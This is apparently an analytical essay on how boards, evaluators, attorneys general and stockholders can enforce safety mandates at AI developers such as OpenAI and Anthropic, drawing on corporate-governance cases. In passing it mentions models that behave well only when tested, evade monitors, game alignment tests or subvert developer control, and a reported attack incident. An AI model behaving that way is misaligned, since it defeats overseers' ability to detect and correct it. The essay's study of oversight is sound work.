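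The foundation then sought changes to the board. The company's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to add some new members and keep the rest for continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change at once. In October Lund and the six other independent directors announced they would leave. At a shareholders' meeting on 14 November, the foundation used its votes to make its own chair, Sørensen, also chair of the company.

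The change held because the foundation had several advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. It could outvote all other shareholders combined. Jørgensen stayed until a successor from inside the company was ready. Investors could see the reason for the change in the share price, and many had lost money under the old leadership. No competitor offered to hire Novo Nordisk's staff as a group, and a drug company's patents and factories stay behind when managers leave. In September Doustdar announced 9,000 job cuts, more than a tenth of the workforce, without provoking a campaign for his predecessor's return.

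All four conditions for a working check were therefore present. The foundation had the votes. Its chair knew the business from his time as chief executive and had sat in on board meetings for months before the board was replaced. He did not depend on Jørgensen, and the new leadership could keep the company running.

The foundation's motive, however, was commercial. Sørensen thought the company had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market, so the foundation wanted it to move faster. Investors would probably have been less accommodating if the foundation had dismissed a successful chief executive for selling a profitable drug too fast.

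Novo Nordisk also complicates the case for independent directors. All seven of them left when they disagreed with the nonprofit owner about the composition of the board. Control by a foundation means that the foundation prevails in such disputes, and supporters of OpenAI's structure want the OpenAI Foundation to have the same power over the company's directors. But oversight then depends almost entirely on the foundation's own judgement. Sørensen now chairs both Novo Nordisk and its foundation, much as Bret Taylor chairs both boards at OpenAI, so he would have to supervise his own decisions.

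### Danish foundations and the long view

Novo Nordisk's arrangement is common in Denmark, where foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. The founder usually gives a controlling stake to a foundation that has no owners and cannot easily sell the stake. A state authority supervises these foundations.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, kept the same owner for longer and replaced their managers less often. According to a widely quoted figure from this group's research, about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies.

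Much of the gap in survival may come from selection. Founders tend to create a foundation after their company has succeeded, so the comparison is between proven businesses and many that were never likely to last. The lower debt is better evidence that foundations plan for the long term. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed foundation-owned companies in Denmark performed no worse than others, which suggests that a nonprofit owner need not harm a business.

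The lower turnover of managers is harder to interpret. A patient owner may keep a good chief executive through a bad year when ordinary shareholders would replace them. But turnover would also be low at a foundation whose directors had grown close to management or had no owner pressing them to act. At an AI developer, patience would help a chief executive who accepted a costly delay, but it would not restrain one who refused to accept it.

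These foundation-owned companies mostly sell things like medicine, beer and freight, whose dangers regulators have understood for decades. Their foundations can concentrate on steady ownership because public agencies decide whether a drug is safe to sell. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to help decide whether the company's AI is safe to release.

### Hershey: a charity that tried to sell

Milton Hershey gave most of his chocolate company to a trust in 1918 to support a school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about 31 per cent of the company's shares and 77 per cent of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in this one stock, which financial advisers would call imprudent. That July the trust disclosed that it was exploring a sale of the company.

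Residents and workers protested, fearing that a buyer would close the local factories. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was then running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. A judge temporarily blocked the sale on 4 September. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion, but on 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to abandon the sale. Most of the trustees left in the following months, and the state passed a law that made a future sale harder.

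Fisher's intervention restrained the charity but not the company's managers, and economists have argued that it hurt the charity's beneficiaries. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff compared the movement of Hershey's share price with the market's around each announcement. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million lost by the trust, which would have supported the school's children. However, share prices do not measure the harm a factory closure does to a town, which was the concern Fisher had raised.

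Five years later, in November 2007, the trust used its votes to replace most of the company's directors because it was dissatisfied with weak results. The chief executive, Richard Lenny, had announced his retirement shortly before. The new board lasted for much the same reasons as the one at Novo Nordisk. The trust had an outright majority of votes and representatives on the board who could follow the business. A successor to Lenny was already in line, and Hershey's brands did not depend on a few hundred people who could quit together.

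Like the Hershey trust, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has almost all of its wealth in a single company, so an ordinary financial adviser would tell it to diversify. The foundation could sell its ordinary shares and keep control through its Class N shares, whereas Hershey's trustees could not have sold the company and kept their power over it. The foundation's directors can therefore reduce the foundation's financial interest in fast growth without giving up their authority. However, a sale large enough to matter could depress the share price and would give investors more say over removing directors.

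### Ben & Jerry's: a mission protected by contract

The consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns, for $326 million in 2000. The merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and integrity. Unilever appointed only a small minority of the board's members, and the independent directors chose their own successors. But Unilever owned all the shares, controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

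The agreement's weakness became plain after two decades. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever came under pressure from investors and American states, and in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's board sued, arguing that it had the right to decide because the matter concerned the social mission, while Unilever treated it as a commercial decision that Unilever could make itself.

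The Ben & Jerry's agreement gave each side "primary" responsibility for different matters and left them to fight over the boundary. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues could lead to the same kind of dispute, over whether a decision counts as a safety issue.

A federal judge refused in August 2022 to suspend the sale while the case went on, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking public statements in support of Palestinian refugees. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the mission, without the consultation the merger agreement required. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September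 and said the company had lost its independence.

Unilever then spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum had already declared the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, unfit to serve, citing an audit of the charitable foundation linked to the brand. Mittal disputed the audit's findings. In December, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. All three were off the board by the start of 2026, while the 2024 lawsuit was still undecided.

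Mittal and her colleagues were the most independent directors in these cases. They had a written mandate and were willing to use it against their parent company in public and in court. But they failed because they had no votes in the parent, no control over money or staff, and no way to enforce the agreement except litigation. In the first lawsuit, the court took about seven weeks to decide whether to suspend the sale, and it ruled against the board.

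A parent company that can write new eligibility rules during a lawsuit, and apply them to the people suing it, can get around the protection that independent appointment was meant to give. Term limits are still a respectable reform, and Magnum could argue that a board that picks its own successors had gone too long without new members. Anthropic's trust would be open to a similar rule change if the company's founders and employees can change the trust's powers.

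Among AI developers, DeepMind's position inside Google is the most similar to that of Ben & Jerry's inside its parent company. Ben & Jerry's had roughly the protection that DeepMind's founders failed to get, a contract that required the parent to respect its mission, and the parent still prevailed. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger position because the Foundation's board could replace company directors who ignored an order to halt a release, without waiting for a court ruling.

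## How does a board find out that something is unsafe?

Directors can act on a danger only if they hear about it, and the people best placed to tell them work for the chief executive. If an experiment shows that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, perhaps a dozen employees see the result, and their managers decide whether to include it in the board's briefing.

### Why a strict board may hear less

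The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled this problem mathematically in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. He wants good advice, but he also wants to pursue his favourite project, which is not quite the best one for shareholders.

The chief executive moves first. He knows something about the company that the directors don't, and chooses whether to tell them. The directors then decide how closely to monitor him. The more effort they put in, the likelier they are to take the choice of project out of his hands. His information improves their advice, but it also gives them more reason to intervene, because they can now tell which project is best. In simplified form, he shares the information only if

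A > (p₁ − p₀) × C

Here A is the value of the advice to the chief executive, C is how much losing control would hurt him, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the board intervenes with and without his information.

Suppose a chief executive gains 3 from the board's advice if he informs it, and loses 10 if the board intervenes and takes control. A friendly board intervenes 30 per cent of the time if he informs it and 10 per cent if he doesn't. Informing it adds 2 to his expected loss, which is less than the 3 he gains, so he tells the board. A stricter board would intervene 60 per cent of the time with the information and 20 per cent without it. Informing this board would add 4 to his expected loss, so he keeps quiet. The strict board therefore intervenes only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the friendly one, and has less information about what to do.

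Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management. In their model, the chief executive shares information with directors because he values their advice. That assumption may not hold at an AI developer. The head of a frontier laboratory may expect little technical help from part-time directors, so even a friendly board might hear little.

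In the model, the directors also have no source of information besides the chief executive. If engineers, auditors or outside evaluators can reach the board directly, the chief executive gains much less by staying silent, and the directors can be strict and still learn about problems. Helen Toner, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, seems to have had no regular source other than the chief executive.

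In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas estimated how outside directors affected company performance, using rules adopted after the Enron scandal that forced some companies to add such directors. They judged how hard it was for an outsider to learn about a company by counting the stock analysts who followed it and checking how closely the analysts' profit forecasts matched each other and the eventual result.

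Duchin and his colleagues found that outside directors improved performance when information about the company was easy to get and worsened it when it was hard to get. The average effect was close to zero, which may explain why earlier researchers found so little. They did not observe what chief executives told their boards, so their results are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Outsiders at complicated companies may instead have failed to understand what they heard.

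An AI developer's finances can be easy for outsiders to understand even when the safety of its models is hard to assess. Anthropic's stock-market listing has given analysts a reason to study its revenue, but they can forecast revenue without knowing whether a model could evade its monitors. If the finding about profits also applies to safety, adding independent directors will help little unless they also get an easier way to learn about the models.

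### Contaminated ice cream and the duty to ask

Under Delaware's Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case about a health-care company, directors cannot defend themselves just by saying that nobody told them. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors breach the duty if they set up no system for reporting serious compliance risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In both cases a plaintiff has to show bad faith, so a poor system alone does not prove a breach. Judges dismissed nearly all such claims until 2019.

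That year the court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a stockholder's lawsuit against the directors and managers of Blue Bell Creameries. Three people had died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories and laid off more than a third of its workers.

According to the complaint, managers had received positive listeria tests and critical inspection reports over several years, but almost none of this reached the board. In the minutes from before the outbreak, the only reference to food safety was a manager's comment that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

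Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had safety manuals, government inspections and regular reports from managers on its operations. The court held that none of this showed that the directors themselves had tried to stay informed. Food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream, yet no board committee was responsible for it. Managers had no instruction to send the board important safety reports, and the directors set aside no regular time to discuss food safety.

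The judges were deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, so they assumed the stockholder's allegations were true. Blue Bell's side settled for $60 million, so the allegations were never tested at trial. Directors could still learn from the decision what a court would look for in their minutes.

### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claims to go ahead.

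According to the company records that Zurn reviewed, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Its members were experienced and received plenty of reports about production, costs and competition with Airbus, but managers decided when to tell them about safety and mostly passed on good news. The board had no channel for receiving employees' internal safety complaints.

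The first crash was on 29 October 2018. The directors held their first call about it 25 days later, and attendance was optional. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that they had treated the crash as a public relations problem and ignored a warning about the aircraft. She therefore allowed a claim under the second part of the duty as well as the first.

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation or product safety and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the federal regulator. Its board had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019.

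On 5 January 2024, more than four years after the committee began work, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel, called a door plug, for a repair and reinstalled it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal.

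A single failure does not prove that the committee was useless, since nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented. But a committee can read only written records, and the workers had left none for managers to pass on. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the regulator reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Some employees also doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. A new committee gives directors more contact with senior managers, but the directors may still hear little from factory workers.

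Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a duty to set up reporting systems within their own areas and to tell their superiors or the board about red flags. The head of safety at an AI developer would breach this duty by deliberately keeping a serious warning from everyone above her, though a stockholder suing her would again have to show bad faith.

### Does the duty reach risks that no law covers?

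Read narrowly, the Caremark duty covers only the company's compliance with the law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply it to business risks that turn out badly. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors, including the claim that they had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. In 2022 it dismissed a similar claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds after hackers used its product to reach thousands of customers. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the stockholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

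If this reading is right, directors could ignore the risk that a model will escape its developer's control unless a statute required the company to manage it.

On the broader reading, the duty covers any danger central to the business. The judges in *Marchand* and Boeing wrote about customers' lives and gave little weight to the companies' compliance with regulators' rules. It would be odd if a board had to monitor listeria but could ignore a product that its chief executive considers a possible danger to humanity. The argument is stronger where the company's charter commits it to developing AI safely, because failing to monitor safety then looks like neglect of the company's purpose.

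The narrow reading has more support in the decided cases. Food and aircraft were both heavily regulated, so neither *Marchand* nor Boeing shows what a court would do without any relevant law. But since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore break the law, and its directors would need a way to find out. The two readings still differ on dangers that the framework leaves out.

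Even on the broader reading, the duty demands little. It can make a board create a reporting channel, but it does not ensure that anything useful comes through it. A board with a safety committee, regular briefings and minutes recording them would probably satisfy the first part, even if the briefings were shallow. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) probably protects the company's directors in this way.

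### Staff, auditors and protected reports

A briefing usually passes through several managers before it reaches the directors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the internal safety panel's recommendations, subject to the SSC's oversight. Unless SSC members see the panel's original recommendation as well as the final decision, they may mistake a dispute for a consensus. Researchers who speak to the committee without their managers present can also describe tests they had no time to run and failures they could not explain.

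Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a more formal channel in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so the executives whose work they examine do not decide what happens to their findings.

Schuett placed internal auditors in the third line. Research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks they create, and risk and safety specialists are the second and help them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the directors. They could discover, for example, that a monitoring system described in a board paper had been switched off during certain tests, as OpenAI's was during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. They could also receive confidential complaints from employees.

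He admitted that auditors create friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on whether they can recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious at an AI developer. An accountant can check whether a required test took place but may not know whether the test was any good. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal auditors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it.

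Employees can report dangers that nobody has designed a control to catch. California's act requires a large developer to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This is the closest thing AI developers' directors have to a legal right to hear employees' safety concerns. But a quarter is a long time when a model can go from training to release in a few months, and a director may not know whom to ask about an anonymous claim.

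Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, employees could anonymously report breaches to the company's responsible scaling officer, who would tell the board about serious confirmed cases. Complaints about the officer's conduct could go to a director. Sam McCandlish now holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. McCandlish is also a co-founder with a vote in Founder LLC. He may handle complaints scrupulously, but an employee worried about a decision by the founders might hesitate to report it to one of them first.

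### The researchers' letter to OpenAI's committee

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, at the start of October 2026. A few days later they wrote to the SSC, the Mission Advisory Council and the internal safety panel. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside safety organisations.

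Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said his managers thought he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing trade secrets. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. These accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

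Wang said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source of a press report about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo but wrote that OpenAI never raised it with them.

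OpenAI rejected their account. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. "These decisions were not about them raising safety concerns," the company wrote. It also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

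The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers cannot easily rebut accusations they have not seen. Companies have to protect secrets, and working on safety does not excuse a breach. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR during an investigation, and by his account OpenAI was still writing the rules for it.

The letter matters for the board whatever OpenAI's motive was. Balesni had been discussing his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and senior executives, so researchers evidently had some direct contact with directors. Other employees may now avoid such contact if they cannot tell which conversations could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI did not say in its public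 statement whether the SSC had examined the dismissals. The committee could read the confidential file without revealing it to anyone outside.

Researchers often detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Korbak and colleagues wrote that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor in this way. If the company's own researchers can no longer follow a model's reasoning, no auditor or whistleblower can tell the directors what it contains.

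### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside the company could also learn whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits from this argument, but the incident supports the argument.

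On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic has carried out most of its pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a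 redaction. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR published two reviews on 5 November of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it had begun before the September pledge. It examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

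In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A director who heard only from management might never learn that informed people disagreed about this.

Outsiders could not check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help competitors go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but it gives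 no reason to keep them from Anthropic's directors, who have a legal duty of confidentiality, or from the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

OpenAI has done less to carry out Altman's promise. It waited until 16 November to announce its evaluators, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

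Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

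The evaluators' contact with employees is much more restricted. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such work yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

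Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that these terms did not meet Altman's promise. He is right, because an employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues.

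### Do the evaluators report to the board?

Accounts of both programmes describe evaluators who publish reports and work with company staff, but mention no right for METR or Apollo to take an urgent finding straight to the SSC, Anthropic's board or its trust. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee that receives outside auditors' reports, and Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but neither amounts to a right for evaluators to call a director before a launch.

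*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense when publication would help an attacker. But directors who learn of a problem from the published report may learn of it too late to stop the release.

Gyges dismisses METR as a check on Anthropic because the company can revoke its access, METR has too few staff, and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses such ties. It accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. Gyges wrote in mid-September, and METR has since publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had stayed below the warning threshold, so the charge that it lacks independence now looks too strong. The point about access still stands, because an evaluator whose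 access managers can revoke has some of the same reasons for caution as a director whom the chief executive can replace.

Even with better access, directors will still need to use their own judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies can report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator can give the board a second opinion based on the same evidence management saw. If the two opinions conflict, as METR's and Anthropic's partly did in November, directors will have to decide which to believe without a measurement that settles the matter.

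## Who can hold the directors to the mandate?

A safety mandate has little force unless someone can remove or sue the directors who ignore it. The mandates at OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to protect everyone, but ordinary people can do neither. At OpenAI, state attorneys general can act for the public because a charity controls the company. At Anthropic, most of the rights to sue belong to stockholders, who often gain when directors put profit first. States have also begun to write safety rules for every large developer, whatever its charter says, though the fines are small.

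### Attorneys general

A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to oversee it. State law therefore gives that job to the attorney general. Judges usually turn away other people whose only complaint is that a charity has neglected its purpose, because otherwise directors, such as those of the OpenAI Foundation, might face a lawsuit over every decision, including from competitors.

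Courts make a few exceptions, such as for some donors who attached conditions to their gifts. In 1964 the California Supreme Court also let a minority of an osteopathic college's trustees sue colleagues who planned to turn the college into a conventional medical school. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation might try a similar suit, but the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and a Delaware judge would not have to follow the California decision.

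Delaware's attorney general supervises the Foundation because it is incorporated there. California's attorney general relies on a state law that makes the office responsible for protecting charities' assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents. The law also covers charities from other states that do business in California. An attorney general can ask a court to stop a transaction, recover misused assets or remove directors. Pennsylvania's attorney general used this kind of authority to block the sale of Hershey in 2002.

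An attorney general's authority is most useful before a deal closes. OpenAI wanted to restructure without a court fight, so the two attorneys general could demand changes in return for not objecting. Delaware's review lasted more than a year, and the state hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Now that the restructuring is complete, an attorney general who is unhappy with the directors has to prove a breach.

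The states also have reasons to be lenient. California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and includes a promise to keep both headquarters in California. The office that supervises the charity therefore serves a state that profits from the company's growth, though this doesn't show that the state traded safety for jobs. But both attorneys general are elected, and voters may reward one who takes on an unpopular company.

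### What the OpenAI agreements add

The California memorandum helps the attorney general learn of problems in time. OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require the Safety and Security Committee to attend, although that committee would know the most about a dispute over a dangerous model. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public information on how often the meetings took place or what they covered.

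The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a charter amendment that weakens its Class N shares, or a move out of the state. The notice period doesn't begin until the notice includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the Foundation for their reasonable costs.

The right to notice does not let an attorney general veto a change. One who opposed it would have about three weeks to persuade the Foundation or ask a judge to stop it. The memorandum also makes the Foundation pay for experts only when they review one of the listed changes, so it would not cover outside engineers if California wanted them to study an incident such as the Hugging Face attack.

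The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given it accurate and complete information, and it reserved all its rights, so it could try to reopen the matter if it discovered that OpenAI had misled it. In June, Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made a stock-market listing difficult, though they could refuse.

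Outsiders can check little of OpenAI's compliance themselves. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the company's commitments and could confirm compliance with only five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it found no public evidence to the contrary, and judged three "potentially noncompliant". The attorneys general can see more than these advocates can, but the public has to trust them to check.

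California's lawsuit of November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack is the most forceful action either state has taken since the restructuring. California is seeking abatement (an order to end a harmful condition), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. A state can seek these remedies from ordinary companies too, so a judge could decide the case without ruling on whether OpenAI's directors put the mission first. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, though the court could avoid this by making OpenAI Group pay.

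### Musk v. Altman and the limits of a private lawsuit

Elon Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he sued in 2024, after founding a competitor. His main claim at the 2026 trial was that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose he gave the money for. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

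According to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, Musk sought Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, as well as $150 billion in damages. If he had won, a court could have had the final say over who ran OpenAI, at the request of the head of a rival company.

The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the case on this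 ground before the trial, because Musk's claims would have been within the time limit if his account was true.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge immediately accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

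The verdict was about timing, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts".

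Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He will probably struggle to win, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what a person knew and when.

The time limit for suing is a serious obstacle in cases like this one. A charity can drift from its purpose through a series of small decisions that each look defensible, and a donor who waits for clear proof may lose the right to sue. An attorney general has longer, since California law generally gives the state ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

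Musk's lawsuit still provided some enforcement by making directors and executives answer questions under oath, including Zico Kolter about the Safety and Security Committee. But few donors could pay for such a case, and those who can may have motives other than upholding the mandate.

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Only stockholders who own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares, alone or together, can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit with the public good. At a listed company, stock worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2 per cent.

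Going public greatly reduces the stake that stockholders in an AI developer need in order to sue. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict, so stockholders would have needed 2 per cent of its shares, worth about $17 billion. Only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few large investors could have met that threshold. Before it went public, Anthropic expected to be worth $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Two per cent of that would be $30 billion, but because Anthropic is now listed, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue.

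Anthropic's listing has therefore made a safety lawsuit much easier to start. An advocacy group could find enough sympathetic stockholders, and many of the company's employees probably each own $2 million of stock. But most stockholders who sue want more money, and the statute lets them complain that directors gave the public too much weight just as easily as that they gave it too little.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not bring such a case. It holds only Class T stock, which has very few shares and no economic rights, so it falls far short of either threshold. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group and could sue, but it would hardly need to, since it can replace the directors.

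People harmed by the company cannot sue over how the directors balance competing interests, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute. Someone injured by an AI system could still bring an ordinary claim for damages, but could not use the mandate to stop a release beforehand.

A stockholder who gets into court faces a legal standard that is lenient toward directors' balancing decisions, and the remedies are narrow. Most charters shield directors from damages for carelessness. Under such a charter, directors with no conflict of interest will usually owe no damages even if they balanced badly. The stockholder would mainly seek an order to stop or reconsider a decision, but a model's release may be hard to reverse by the time a court rules.

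Stockholders will also find it hard to prove that directors neglected a public benefit that the directors themselves defined. A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it generally chooses its own measures and needs no outside check. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's filing gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

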